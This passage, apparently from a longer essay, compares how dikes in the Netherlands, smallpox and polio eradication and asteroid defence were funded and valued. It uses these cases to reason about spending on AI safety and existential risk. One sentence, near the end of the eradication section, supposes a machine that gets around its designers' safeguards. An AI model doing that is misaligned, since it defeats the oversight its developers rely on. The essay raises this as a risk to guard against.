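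| Height of dike | Chance of flood each year | Cost of one more centimetre | Expected losses it prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.25 m | 1 in 50 | 0.4 million guilders | 970 million guilders |
| 5.00 m | 1 in 10,000 | 0.4 million | 4.8 million |
| 5.83 m | 1 in 125,000 | 0.4 million | 0.4 million |
| 6.50 m | 1 in 940,000 | 0.4 million | 0.05 million |

Van Dantzig's own model was more elaborate, and allowed for dikes that sink relative to the sea by perhaps 70 centimetres a century. He admitted that he knew several of the quantities badly. Giving each its least favourable reasonable value produced a height of 6.73 metres for central Holland. He thought this too pessimistic and judged about 6.00 metres safe enough. The errors have a limited effect because the height depends on the logarithm of D, so doubling the estimated damage adds only 23 centimetres.

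This also helped with the question of how much to allow for human lives, which he did not think mathematics could settle. He looked at what the state paid to save lives elsewhere, for example by guarding railway crossings, and found that the amounts varied enormously. But any sum that seemed acceptable for a life would hardly change the height of the dike. He proposed multiplying the value of the property by a factor to cover both lives and the disruption of a flood, and left the choice of factor to the responsible authorities.

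### From the best height to the legal standard

Politicians later chose a standard of 1 in 10,000 a year for South Holland, which corresponds to a water level of 5.00 metres in the simplified model. TU Delft explains that people expected dikes built to this standard to fail even less often. Later studies found that most dikes were more likely to fail than their standard implied, because the ground in or under a dike can give way before the water reaches the top. Many river dikes designed for water levels with a probability of 1 in 1,250 a year had a flood probability nearer 1 in 100. Since 2017, Dutch standards have set an allowable probability of flooding instead of a water level that the dike must withstand.

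Economists have also corrected the theory. In *Optimal safety standards for dike-ring areas*, Eijgenraam calls van Dantzig's solution "both incomplete and wrong" for a growing economy. Van Dantzig returned to the same flood probability each time the dikes were raised. In *From optimal to practical safety standards for dike-ring areas*, Eijgenraam argues that the government should instead keep the expected yearly loss within a fixed range, so the allowable flood probability has to fall as the land behind the dike becomes more valuable.

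### What van Dantzig could measure

Van Dantzig had reliable tide records going back to 1888, but he was using several decades of data to estimate an event that might happen once in 100,000 years. He acknowledged that nobody could be sure the pattern in the records would hold for such rare floods, and the highest floods on record already tended to be somewhat higher than it predicted. There are no comparable records from which to make estimates about the Singularity.

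*Will there be warning shots?*, from the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that smaller AI accidents may not take the place of small floods, because an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence does not destroy a tenth of the planet. If that is right, a long run of minor accidents would be poor evidence about the chance of a catastrophe. Minor accidents might still show which kinds of failure become more common as machines improve, but that is much less information than a curve that gives the probability of the worst case.

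The Dutch also knew what to build and roughly what it would achieve. Another metre of dike cost 40.1 million guilders and cut the chance of the sea coming over the top by a factor of about 20. People can try to estimate the damage from a catastrophe caused by AI, but nobody has measured how much a million dollars of safety research reduces its probability. The equation for the best level of spending can't be solved without that figure, so Charles Jones has to assume one in his formula for spending on AI.

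Finally, the state could tax people to pay for the dikes. Once a dike is at its best height, another guilder spent on it prevents only a guilder of expected losses, so a citizen who has paid the levy has little reason to send more. At the old height of 3.25 metres, a guilder spent on the next centimetre would have prevented about 2,400 guilders of losses. But a citizen in 1952 could not have paid for that centimetre on his own, because raising the dike at all had a fixed cost of 110 million guilders. He would probably have done more good by pressing the government to raise the dikes than by sending it his savings.

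A Dutch taxpayer can do his part by paying the flood-defence levy. No authority collects a similar levy for AI safety from everyone it would protect, so each person has to decide how much to give.

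## Smallpox and polio: what governments paid and what volunteers gave

The World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations' health agency, could not tax anyone when its member states decided to eradicate smallpox. It also could not fine a country for neglecting its part, the way a Dutch water board fined a farmer. The campaign still succeeded, and governments paid nearly all of its modest cost. The American campaign against polio relied on coins from millions of ordinary people, and private donors still pay for part of the work against the disease.

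### The price of ending smallpox

In 1958 Viktor Zhdanov, a Soviet deputy health minister, proposed that WHO eradicate smallpox. The member states agreed the next year but set aside no special funds. Until 1966, WHO had at most one medical officer at headquarters and four or five in the field working on eradication, according to *Lessons and Benefits*, a chapter of WHO's history of the campaign (Fenner, Henderson, Arita and colleagues, 1988). In 1966 the member states debated a ten-year plan that would take $2.4 million a year from WHO's budget. D. A. Henderson, the American doctor who led the campaign, said in an interview that the plan needed 58 votes and got 60 (Henderson and Klepac, 2013, *Lessons from the eradication of smallpox*).

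The enlarged programme began in January 1967, when smallpox was killing perhaps 1.5 to 2 million people a year. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in October 1977, and WHO's members endorsed the finding of eradication in May 1980. WHO's smallpox staff grew to 50 in 1967 and later to more than 100, alongside tens of thousands of national health workers. The spending from 1967 to 1979 came to about $298 million:

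| Source of the money | Millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Countries where smallpox was endemic (always present) | 200 |
| WHO's voluntary fund | 38 |
| WHO's regular budget | 34 |
| Direct aid from one country to another | 24 |
| Other United Nations bodies | 2 |

Fenner and colleagues estimate that smallpox had been costing the world more than $1,350 million a year. About $350 million of this fell on rich countries, which no longer had the disease but still had to vaccinate their people and check travellers. The United States alone spent or lost $150 million in 1968, and nine Americans died from the vaccine that year. In poor countries, most of the cost was the lost output of people who died.

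Miller, Barrett and Henderson, in *Control and Eradication*, calculate the return on the campaign. They add up the costs to poor and rich countries to get savings of $1,420 million a year. If these savings last forever and the discount rate is 3 per cent, they are worth

1,420 / 0.03 ≈ 47,300 million dollars

The return is 159 to 1 on the whole $298 million, or 483 to 1 on the $98 million of international money alone. The larger figure assumes that the endemic countries would have spent their $200 million anyway, which is roughly what Henderson believed. *Remarkable solutions to impossible problems*, a study of the lessons of smallpox for malaria campaigns, quotes him as saying that most of these countries spent little more on eradication than they had been spending on control.

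Both ratios assume that without the campaign, smallpox would have cost as much every year as it did in 1967. That is doubtful, because about 30 countries had stopped its spread in the seven years before the enlarged programme. On the other hand, the estimates value a death in India at only about $825, which is what the victim would have produced minus what they would have consumed. Using any ordinary value of a statistical life would make the benefit many times larger. Henderson helped write both works, but even if they overstated the return tenfold, the campaign would still have been well worth its cost.

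The same figures imply that the rich countries had about a billion people. If those countries had paid all the international money, each person's fair share would have been roughly 10 cents, paid once through taxes.

Few people gave to smallpox eradication, but an extra private gift might still have done a great deal of good. Most donations to the programme came as goods or were tied to one country, and WHO had little money it could spend freely. In western and central Africa, the United States paid for everything except petrol, vehicle repairs and the teams' daily allowances, which WHO had to cover. Fenner and colleagues say that most of the programmes could not have operated without such flexible money.

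### From vaccinating everyone to finding every case

At first, governments relied mainly on mass vaccination. Suppose that a patient would infect R other people if nobody were immune. If a share p of the population is immune, the patient infects R(1 − p) people on average, and the disease dies out when this number stays below 1, which requires

p > 1 − 1/R

If R is 5, more than 80 per cent of people must be immune. That is hard to achieve in a country with few roads and clinics, and even when average coverage is high, there can be villages where hardly anyone has had the vaccine.

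The enlarged programme added surveillance and containment, in which teams looked for cases, isolated the patients and vaccinated the people around them. If a patient would otherwise infect five people and a team protects nine out of ten of those at risk, the patient infects half a person on average, and the outbreak can die out even in a poorly vaccinated district. This worked partly because smallpox spread more slowly than most experts had thought. Of the 21 countries in the western and central African programme, 17 were free of the disease within two years.

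In India, reports from clinics arrived too late to be useful. Henderson writes that 130,000 health workers periodically searched every village, and eventually every house, within ten days. The first searches found tens or even hundreds of cases in places that had reported none. India had its last case little more than 18 months after the first search. In Indonesia, workers took a picture of the rash to schools, because children between 8 and 12 usually knew which houses had smallpox. The campaign needed a great deal from ordinary people, mostly information and a willingness to accept the vaccine.

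Henderson thinks better vaccine mattered even more than containment. When laboratories in Canada and the Netherlands tested the vaccine intended for the programme in 1967, they found perhaps 80 per cent or more of it seriously substandard. By 1973 all the vaccine in the programme met the standard. A cheap forked needle also cut the amount needed per person to a quarter.

### Why rich countries gained by paying for poor ones

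Eradication is a weakest-link good because a disease that survives in one country can return to all the others. If p₁ to pₙ are the levels of immunity in n countries and p* is the level that stops the disease from spreading, vaccination eradicates it only if

min(p₁, …, pₙ) ≥ p*

Miller and colleagues report that by 2004 the polio campaign had cost more than $3 billion and involved some 20 million volunteers over 16 years. Leaders in the Nigerian state of Kano then refused the vaccine, claiming that it contained the AIDS virus and drugs that cause sterility. Polio spread to nine countries that had been free of it.

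When a country only controls a disease, its neighbours import fewer cases and have less reason to spend money on control themselves. Eradication gives rich countries a reason to pay for poor ones, because a country can stop vaccinating only when the disease is gone everywhere. Barrett's *Eradication versus control* calculates what the United States gained from smallpox eradication. Saving $150 million a year forever is worth about $5 billion at a discount rate of 3 per cent, and the whole international bill was about $100 million. The United States would have gained about 50 times its outlay even if it had paid the whole bill.

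So there should have been no free riding, yet the programme was always short of money. The United States gave the most, but the programme met its needs only after other countries, especially Sweden, gave more. Barrett suggests that the United States may have hoped others would pay, or thought it fair for them to do so. The benefits were also spread so thinly among Americans that no group had much reason to lobby for them. In a later paper, *The Smallpox Eradication Game* (2007), Barrett concludes that success was not inevitable.

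India had a strong incentive to eradicate smallpox. Barrett reports that it gained about as much from eradication as the United States, for an extra cost of about $17 million a year. India had tried on its own and failed because it lacked the technical and managerial skill. Outside money and expertise could fix this, much as a water board's common fund could raise the lowest stretch of a dike. They would have helped less where a government refused to take part, as happened in Kano.

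### Dimes for a polio vaccine

As other infections faded in rich countries during the 1940s and 1950s, polio became more common and left many survivors visibly paralysed. President Franklin Roosevelt, who was partly paralysed, supported a new charity, the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis. In 1938 the entertainer Eddie Cantor asked radio listeners to send dimes to the White House and called the appeal the March of Dimes. About 2.7 million dimes ($270,000) arrived. The appeal was repeated every year and drew millions of donors, and the charity later renamed itself the March of Dimes. Henderson credits the foundation with paying for the laboratories that created the polio vaccine.

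Knowledge of how to make a vaccine is a single-best-effort good, but the money for the laboratory is an aggregate effort, so every donation adds to it. People who could never have done the research could therefore still help produce the vaccine, as long as someone collected their dimes and knew which scientists to fund.

The foundation also paid for the 1954 trial of Jonas Salk's vaccine. About 1.8 million American schoolchildren took part, most of them only for comparison, without an injection. In some districts, investigators offered the vaccine to second graders and compared them with first and third graders. In others, children whose parents agreed received either the vaccine or a placebo at random, and neither the families nor the doctors knew which.

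Thomas Francis, who ran the evaluation, announced the results in April 1955. In the randomised districts, polio paralysed 33 of about 201,000 vaccinated children and 115 of about 201,000 given a placebo. The rates were 16 and 57 per 100,000, a reduction of about 72 per cent. Among the children in those districts who had no injections, the rate was 36 per 100,000. These children tended to come from poorer families and had more often gained immunity from a mild infection in early childhood. If Francis had compared the vaccinated children only with this group, he would have put the reduction at about 55 per cent.

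So the donors learned within a year roughly how well the vaccine worked, whereas few people who marched for disarmament ever found out what their effort had achieved.

### Rotary and the unfinished campaign

Rotary International, a network of local service clubs, began raising money in 1985 to vaccinate children against polio worldwide. In 1988 WHO's members adopted the goal of eradicating the disease. Henderson calls this "an emotional rather than a rational decision", because there was no plan or budget. *Challenges to global measles eradication* notes that the work was supposed to take 12 years.

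Rotary puts its total contribution at more than $3 billion, according to Daily Pakistan's *Rotary renews support for Pakistan's polio eradication efforts*. With about 1.2 million members at any one time, that comes to some $60 per member each year since 1985. The average member has given less, because part of the total is matching money from the Gates Foundation. Barrett argues that Rotary and other foundations lowered the cost to governments and created political pressure at home for governments to pay more. By adding to that pressure, a member who wrote to a politician may have brought in far more money than a donation would have.

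The campaign has cut wild polio from an estimated 350,000 cases a year in 1988 to a few dozen. The wild virus is still endemic in Afghanistan and Pakistan. Afghanistan had 42 cases by late October 2026, twice as many as in all of 2025 (Memish and Ahmed, *To end polio, we must reach children still being missed*, 2026). Pakistan had nine by November, down from 31 in 2025 and 74 in 2024 (Arab News, *Japan announces $4.3 million grant for Pakistan's anti-polio campaign*, 2026). Outbreaks also come from the oral vaccine, whose weakened live virus can spread among unvaccinated people and regain its ability to paralyse.

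Governments have meanwhile cut their support. Arab News' *Ending polio still possible as funding cut by 30 percent* (2025) reported that the Global Polio Eradication Initiative, the partnership that runs the campaign, would have 30 per cent less to spend in 2026 and was $1.7 billion short up to 2029. In March 2026 the British government ended the support it had given since 1988. About a week later a sewage sample from London contained poliovirus, as UK Fundraising's *Charity calls for government funding action as poliovirus detected again* (2026) reports. In Africa, campaigns reached 168 million children in the first nine months of 2026. But in Ake's *World Polio Day* (2026), WHO's regional director said that extra vaccination rounds against an outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo had no funding.

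Private giving cannot easily make up the difference. The campaign lost $133 million it had expected from the United States in 2025, nearly twice Rotary's average annual contribution. TRT World's *WHO warns US cuts may delay polio eradication* quotes the Gates Foundation as saying that no foundation could fill the gap.

Whether it is worth giving more money depends mainly on the chance of eradicating polio. *The economics of malaria control and elimination* puts the cost of the last stage at $18 million for each case avoided, using figures from about 2016. That would be terrible value if the only aim were to prevent next year's cases. But Barrett cites an estimate that the world would save $1.5 billion a year once it could stop vaccinating, which is worth $50 billion today at a 3 per cent discount rate. On that estimate, filling the $1.7 billion funding gap would be worthwhile if it raised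 the chance of success by at least 3.4 percentage points.

Miller and colleagues doubt that the world could ever safely stop vaccinating. If they are right, most of the $50 billion disappears. Critics writing in the journal *Science* in 2006 advised WHO not to proceed. *Some lessons for malaria from the Global Polio Eradication Initiative* reports their view that the money would do more good in general vaccination programmes.

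### When a small gift is useful

The polio foundation's donors could see the disease in their own neighbourhoods, which made them willing to give. The foundation had a plan that could use millions of small sums, and with so many people giving, each dime was likely to join enough others to pay for a laboratory or a trial. The trial's results showed what the money had bought, so the foundation could decide whether to go ahead and the public had a reason to trust it.

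The value of an additional gift depended most directly on the plan. Japan's grant to Pakistan buys more than 28 million doses for $4.3 million, or about 15 cents each, so even a very small gift can pay for vaccine. But more vaccine achieves little where workers can't reach the children safely. Each national drive in Pakistan needs more than 400,000 workers who can do so, and in September 2026 gunmen killed two police officers guarding a vaccination team.

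An invisible danger might deserve as much money as a visible one, but it would attract fewer donors. The GiveWell writer who declined to fund the Singularity Institute questioned what it would do with more money, which is the right question to ask about any appeal, however frightening the threat.

### The campaigns that failed

People concerned with existential risk sometimes take encouragement from the eradication of smallpox. The Future of Life Institute, which works to reduce such risks, gave its 2020 award to Zhdanov and William Foege, an American doctor who helped develop the containment strategy. Grace lists disease eradication and existential risk reduction together as global public goods that the world undersupplies. Indiana University Libraries' *post eradication* says of disease in general that "if we can do it once, we can do it again."

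One can object that people choose smallpox as an example because it succeeded. The same web page quotes Barrett's remark that every earlier attempt to eradicate a disease had failed. Henderson lists four such attempts, against hookworm, yellow fever, yaws and malaria. Counting smallpox and the unfinished campaigns against polio and guinea worm, one of seven campaigns against human diseases has succeeded. Unlike a nuclear war that nobody survives, these failures left records, so we can include them in the calculation.

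The campaign to eradicate malaria ran from 1955 to 1969 and relied mainly on spraying the insecticide DDT on the inside walls of houses, where mosquitoes rest. *Some Lessons for the Future from the Global Malaria Eradication Programme (1955–1969)* (Nájera, González-Silva and Alonso, 2011) describes planners who believed they already knew enough and saw no need for further research. They discouraged local changes to the plan and preferred newly trained staff to experienced malaria specialists. Yet some mosquitoes had resisted DDT as early as 1951, and parasite resistance to chloroquine, one of the main drugs, was confirmed by 1960. The United States, which had supplied more than 85 per cent of WHO's special malaria fund, stopped paying in 1963. After a severe epidemic in Ceylon (now Sri Lanka), which had been a model for training malaria specialists, WHO's members went back in 1969 to controlling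 malaria instead of trying to eradicate it.

Malaria eradication failed although it cost more than $2.5 billion between 1957 and 1975, over eight times as much as the successful smallpox programme, and WHO employed 500 to 600 specialists on it. Smallpox was an easier target, with a recognisable rash, no animal host and a vaccine that gave lasting protection. The smallpox programme's managers also kept changing their methods when they learned something new. A plan that can spend a lot of money can therefore still fail if the people in charge cannot find out that it isn't working and change it.

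Counting the failed malaria programme lowers the return but still leaves it high. The smallpox and malaria campaigns together cost about $2.8 billion. Even if the malaria programme had achieved nothing, the $47 billion gained from the smallpox campaign would have repaid the cost of both about 17 times. This estimate leaves out other failed campaigns and changes in prices, but also the malaria programme's achievements, which included considerable success in 25 countries, according to *The Global Health System*. Someone in the 1950s who could not tell which disease would be easier to eradicate might reasonably have supported both efforts.

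This sum does not include the failure's effect on fundraising for smallpox. Fenner and colleagues report that money was harder to raise because some aid agencies refused to fund another eradication campaign.

This kind of averaging works less well for existential risks. Governments could fail to eradicate malaria and still eradicate smallpox later, but nobody could learn from a failure that caused human extinction. The kind of machine Kurzweil feared, one that could get around its designers' safeguards, would also be more like the malaria mosquito than the smallpox virus, because a method that worked at first might later fail.

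## Asteroid defence: a natural threat to human survival with a known probability

Nobody could record a human extinction afterwards, as people did with failed eradication campaigns, but people can estimate the chance that an asteroid will cause one. The evidence comes from craters that formed on the Moon before humans existed and have lasted because there is no wind or rain to wear them away. The National Research Council's *Defending Planet Earth* (2010) explains that scientists combined pictures of these craters with the ages of lunar rocks to learn how the rate of impacts has varied.

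Asteroid impacts also resemble the problem that worried Yudkowsky and Anissimov more than floods or smallpox do, because a large enough asteroid could kill everybody.

### How often asteroids hit

*Costs of extinction risk mitigation* (2016), from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, reproduces the National Research Council's estimates of the average time between impacts. The last column of the table below is calculated from the column before it.

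| Diameter | Scale of the damage | Average interval | Chance in a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 m | Explosion in the air | 200 years | 2 in 5 |
| 50 m | Local | 2,000 years | 1 in 20 |
| 140 m | Regional | 30,000 years | 1 in 300 |
| 1 km | Possible global catastrophe | 700,000 years | 1 in 7,000 |
| 5 km | Global catastrophe | 30 million years | 1 in 300,000 |
| 10 km | Mass extinction | 100 million years | 1 in 1 million |

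Estimates of how often large asteroids hit Earth have changed little. Gerrard and Barber (1997), in *Asteroids and Comets*, reported that an object a kilometre wide hits Earth about once in 500,000 years. But they also reported that one about 100 metres wide hits about every 300 years, whereas the later table gives a much longer interval even for objects half that size.

### What a survey finds out

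The average rate of impacts is the same for every century, but whether an asteroid will hit Earth in this one depends on where the asteroids are now. Astronomers photograph the same part of the sky several times and look for points of light that move. Each new position narrows down an object's orbit, until astronomers can calculate its path for the next hundred years.

Let R be the chance of an impact in the next century before anyone looks, and f the share of asteroids that a survey finds. If all of those will miss, the remaining risk is roughly

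R × (1 − f)

In *How cost-effective are efforts to detect near-Earth-objects?*, Newberry (2021) takes R to be 1 in 5,000 for asteroids between 1 and 10 kilometres wide. Surveys since the mid-1990s have found over 95 per cent of those at least a kilometre wide and shown that the ones found would miss Earth, which would bring the risk down to 1 in 100,000 or less. Ord's estimate in *The Precipice* is 1 in 120,000. For asteroids of 10 kilometres or more, the chance of an impact fell from 1 in 1.5 million to 1 in 150 million.

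By 2025, astronomers had found fewer than half of the asteroids at least 140 metres wide. Comets are even harder to find because they spend most of their time far from the Sun. Gerrard and Barber expected only 250 to 500 days' warning of a comet on its first recorded visit.

### The alarm over 2024 YR4

Astronomers discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 at the end of December 2024. On 27 January 2025 its estimated chance of hitting the Earth passed 1 per cent. Two days later the International Asteroid Warning Network sent the United Nations its first formal asteroid warning, according to Space Daily's *On January 27, 2025, asteroid 2024 YR4 crossed the 1% impact-probability threshold* (2026). The estimate peaked at 3.1 per cent, for a possible impact on 22 December 2032. Live Science's *'City killer' asteroid will narrowly miss the moon, James Webb Telescope reveals* (2026) calls these the highest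 odds ever for an asteroid collision. An asteroid of this size could destroy a city but would not threaten humanity.

The probability rose before it fell because astronomers calculate it from the range of places where the asteroid might be on the day. Suppose, to simplify, that the range is a line 400,000 kilometres long that crosses the Earth, which is about 12,700 kilometres wide, and that every point on the line is equally likely. The chance of a collision is then 12,700 / 400,000, or about 3 per cent. If better observations halve the line and the Earth is still on it, the chance doubles to about 6 per cent. If later observations leave the Earth outside the line, the chance drops to zero. So the probability can rise for weeks even if the asteroid is going to miss.

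Further observations soon ruled out a collision with the Earth in 2032, but by June 2025 the asteroid had a 4.3 per cent chance of hitting the Moon. In February 2026, two astronomers used the James Webb Space Telescope to find the asteroid when no other observatory could (Strickland, 2026, *New data shows asteroid 2024 YR4 will narrowly miss the moon*). It will pass the Moon at a distance of 22,900 kilometres. *Thermophysical characterization of the potentially hazardous near-Earth object 2024 YR4* (Farnocchia, 2026) puts its width at about 61 metres and reports that it cannot hit the Earth or the Moon for at least 100 years.

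If the odds are right, about 97 of every 100 asteroids given a 3 per cent chance of hitting Earth should miss, so this alarm was not a mistake. Astronomers can settle whether an asteroid will hit by observing it again a few weeks later with a better telescope, but people who worry about AI have no similar way to settle their disagreements.

### Moving an asteroid

To make an asteroid miss the Earth, someone has to shift it by up to the Earth's radius, about 6,400 kilometres. If we treat its path as a straight line, changing its speed by 2 centimetres a second is enough ten years before impact. One year before impact, the change must be ten times as great.

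NASA tested asteroid deflection on 26 September 2022 by crashing DART, a spacecraft of about 500 kilograms, into the asteroid Dimorphos. Dimorphos is 151 metres wide and circles a larger asteroid, so astronomers could measure the effect by timing its orbit. Each orbit had taken 11 hours and 55 minutes, and the collision shortened it by 33 minutes, much more than scientists had predicted.

The European spacecraft Hera has since gone to examine the asteroid. IT-Online's *Hera reveals stadium-sized crater from controlled asteroid impact* (2026) describes an asteroid tumbling chaotically, with a crater across its width and hundreds of boulders in orbit. Michael Kueppers, the mission's scientist, says in The Straits Times' *New images reveal crater on asteroid struck by DART spacecraft* (2026) that scientists need this information before they can use the method on another asteroid. Hera is due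 to release two small satellites for a closer look in January 2027. Europe also plans to send a mission called Ramses to the asteroid Apophis, which will pass safely about 32,000 kilometres above the Earth in April 2029, according to ETV Bharat's *Hera Probe Reveals Stadium-Sized Crater On Asteroid Hit By NASA Spacecraft* (2026).

DART's success is less reassuring about asteroids large enough to cause human extinction. An asteroid 10 kilometres wide has about 290,000 times the volume of Dimorphos, the asteroid DART hit, and current technology may not be able to deflect it.

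Defences can also be dangerous. Gerrard and Barber thought in 1997 that only nuclear explosives could move a large asteroid, and that keeping them ready would be a greater threat than the asteroids. China had recently refused to sign a ban on nuclear tests, saying it might need the weapons against asteroids. Carl Sagan warned that whoever can push an asteroid away from the Earth can also push one towards it. Edward Teller, who helped develop the hydrogen bomb, told Gerrard and Barber that the benefits of countries working together far outweighed the danger of misuse. DART carried no explosives, which answers part of the objection, but Sagan's warning applies to any method that works well enough.

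### The estimate of $16 to $32 billion a year

Writers on extinction often say that the world should spend $16 to $32 billion a year on asteroid defence. RealClearScience's *How Much Should We Spend to Avert Our Own Extinction?* attributes this figure to Matheny's *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction* (2007) and compares it with an American planetary defence budget of $150 million in 2020. Matheny wrote that ordinary values of a statistical life would justify the spending even if humanity had only one generation left.

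The range first appeared ten years earlier, in Gerrard and Barber's article. An astronomer had calculated that four times in a million years, an object would arrive that killed a billion people. That makes 4 billion deaths in a million years, or 4,000 a year on average. At $4 to $8 million a life, the yearly loss is

4,000 × $4 million = $16 billion  to  4,000 × $8 million = $32 billion

So the estimate doesn't include the risk of extinction. It also measures the value of removing the whole danger, which is very different from the cost of reducing it. In 1992, NASA's advisers proposed a worldwide survey for $50 million plus $10 million a year.

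The surveys have since made the estimate out of date. Newberry assumes that an asteroid between 1 and 10 kilometres wide would kill 1.9 billion people. At the old risk of 1 in 5,000 a century, that means 3,800 expected deaths a year, close to Gerrard and Barber's estimate. At the updated risk of 1 in 120,000, it means about 160 deaths a year, and the same values of life would justify spending only $0.6 to $1.3 billion a year. The surveys had cost about $600 million in total.

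Other estimates differ mainly in how they value the loss. Insurance Journal (2017) reports one, based on a book by the American judge Richard Posner, that assumes a loss of $3 quadrillion and a 1 in 250,000 chance each year. The expected loss is therefore $12 billion a year, while actual spending was about $50 million.

The science writer Bryan Walsh also counted future generations. He valued 3 quadrillion lives at $50,000 each and put the yearly chance of an extinction-sized impact at 0.000005 per cent. Those inputs give $7.5 trillion a year, about 9 per cent of the world economy. RealClearScience reports his answer as $750 trillion, more than nine times the world economy, and calls it preposterous. That figure is 100 times too high, probably because someone read the percentage as a plain number. The corrected figure is still enormous, but it's close to the top of the range that Leigh cited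 for AI.

### What it costs to lower the risk of extinction

AI Impacts tried to use asteroid defence to estimate the cost of reducing extinction risk in general, with AI as the eventual target. Michael Wulfsohn did the research and Grace edited it. He assumed that a survey and deflection programme would cost $250 million a year, that an extinction-sized object arrives with a probability of 1 in 100 million a year, and that the programme would stop half of them. Over the 86 years from 2015 to 2100, the programme lowers the probability of extinction by

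86 × (1 / 100,000,000) × 0.5 = 0.00000043, or 0.000043 per cent

To compare different risks, he scaled this up to a reduction of 0.01 per cent:

(0.01 / 0.000043) × $250 million ≈ $58 billion a year

The $58 billion would have to be spent every year until 2100, for a total of about $5 trillion. Asteroid defence could not achieve such a reduction, because the total risk of extinction from asteroids over that period is less than a hundredth of 0.01 per cent. The figure is useful only for converting between money and risk.

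With 8 billion people alive, halving a 1 in 100 million yearly risk of human extinction would save 40 expected lives a year. At $250 million, each life saved would cost about $6 million, and Newberry reports that governments value a statistical life at around $9 million. The programme would therefore be worth its cost even without counting the benefit to future generations or any smaller impacts it prevented.

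The programme's effectiveness is the least certain of the three inputs, so even for asteroids, nobody really knows how much risk the money removes. Wulfsohn took the 50 per cent figure from Matheny. Newberry uses a placeholder of "at least 5%" for the chance that early detection would avert the damage, and at 5 per cent the price rises to $580 billion a year.

Wulfsohn made the same calculation for climate change:

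| Measure | Cost per year | Cut in extinction risk by 2100 | Yearly cost per 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and deflecting asteroids | $250 million | 0.000043% | $58 billion |
| Cutting greenhouse gas emissions | $1.2 to $3.1 trillion | 0.0088% | $1.3 to $3.5 trillion |
| Geoengineering (deliberately cooling the planet) | $1 to $10 billion | 0.0088% | $1.1 to $11.4 billion |

His range therefore runs from $1.1 billion to $3.5 trillion, a factor of about 3,000, and both ends come from climate change. They rest on a rough estimate that climate change has a 0.01 per cent chance of causing an extinction-scale catastrophe in the next 200 years. He assumed that this chance would fall in proportion to the chance of 6°C of warming.

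AI Impacts gives several reasons to doubt that these prices apply to AI. The sources of risk differ greatly, so the cost of reducing one may be a poor guide to the cost of reducing another. Some safety measures cost society nothing, and nuclear disarmament saves money. An agreement not to race to build a superintelligent machine might also need little spending. Wulfsohn also chose asteroids and climate change because data were available. People tend to collect data on measures that already look worthwhile, so his examples may be unusually cheap.

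His prices, however, are averages for complete programmes, including the last and least productive dollars. Little money had gone into AI safety in 2016, so with diminishing returns, the first dollars might achieve far more. The climate and asteroid programmes also prevent smaller disasters, so it is unfair to count their full cost as the cost of preventing extinction.

### What a long record of survival can rule out

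Asteroids are only one natural danger, and some may still be undiscovered. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, avoided having to list them all by asking how long humanity has already survived. If natural causes produce extinction at a constant yearly rate μ, the chance of surviving t years is

e^(−μt)

*Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the annual extinction rate μ were 1 in 14,000, the chance of lasting that long would be about one in a million, so the true rate is almost certainly lower. If μ were 1 in 87,000, the chance would be 1 in 10, so the true rate is probably below that too. The genus *Homo* has lasted some 2 million years, and using that figure instead lowers the second bound to 1 in 870,000.

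Surviving the Cold War was weak evidence that the danger had been small, because only survivors can look back. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested whether the same problem weakens their result. Suppose extinction usually came within 1,000 years. A few species might still develop science, but typically early, so they would look back on a short history. A long history is therefore still good evidence of a low extinction rate. The argument fails only if science almost always takes close to 200,000 years to appear. They think this is implausible, partly because art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa more than 100,000 years before they spread through Europe.

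McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, reports Ord's estimates from *The Precipice*, which look like this beside the bounds:

| Risk | Chance per century | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from an asteroid | 1 in 1,000,000 | Impact record and surveys |
| All natural extinction, probable upper bound | 1 in 870 | 200,000 years of survival |
| The same, for the genus *Homo* | 1 in 8,700 | 2 million years of survival |
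| All natural existential risk | 1 in 10,000 | Ord's estimate |
| AI, in this century | 1 in 10 | Ord's judgement |

Humanity's survival record puts no limit on the last figure. We have never lived alongside machines more intelligent than ourselves, so t = 0, and the formula gives 1 for every value of μ, which rules nothing out. Even 81 years of survival with nuclear weapons only show, by the 1-in-10 standard, that the yearly risk of extinction is probably below 1 in 35.

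McAleese also distinguishes state risks, which build up for as long as people remain exposed, from step risks, which come with a single transition. Asteroids are a state risk. The arrival of superintelligent machines would be a step risk, and years without disaster beforehand are little evidence of how dangerous the transition would be.

The lack of a bound doesn't show that Ord's estimate of 1 in 10 or the AI researchers' survey answers are correct, since a harmless new technology would have no track record either.

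### A telescope paid for by donations

In 2012 the B612 Foundation, a charity set up by astronauts and scientists to protect the Earth from asteroids, announced that it would build a space telescope, Sentinel, with donated money. Sentinel would orbit the Sun inside the Earth's orbit and look outwards for the heat of asteroids too dark to see easily in visible light. B612 expected it to cost about $450 million.

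Donations fell far short of that sum. NASA had agreed to help with communications, but ended the agreement in 2015 after B612 missed its deadlines. The foundation later gave up the telescope. In 2022, NASA committed about $1.2 billion to its own infrared telescope, NEO Surveyor.

Like the village well, the Sentinel telescope would be useless if only half built. It also lacked visible victims like those who had moved people to send dimes for polio. Gerrard and Barber had noticed in the 1990s that a "giggle factor" kept the public from taking the subject seriously.

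B612 did better with a smaller project in which each discovery was useful on its own. Its researchers wrote software that searches old telescope images for asteroids, and in 2022 they announced that it had found more than 100.

### Whether one state will pay

Asteroid defence is a single-best-effort good: the most effective single effort determines how well everyone is protected, so one rich country might pay for it alone. The Richmond Fed's *Asteroid Defense and Types of Public Goods* (2015) makes this argument and notes that rich countries have done the most. If that holds, private gifts matter little.

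The American figures support the first half of the claim. On Newberry's assumptions, the surveys saved an expected 19,000 lives. About 4 per cent of the world's people are American, so about 760 of those lives would be American. At $9 million each, they were worth $6.8 billion to the United States, 11 times the $600 million the surveys cost.

The United States was slow to act even though it had so much to gain. In 1995 a NASA astronomer said that fewer people were searching for asteroids worldwide than worked in one McDonald's restaurant, though a colleague objected that there were at least 20 full-time astronomers. In 2005 Congress told NASA to find 90 per cent of asteroids at least 140 metres wide by 2020, but NASA missed the target by a wide margin.

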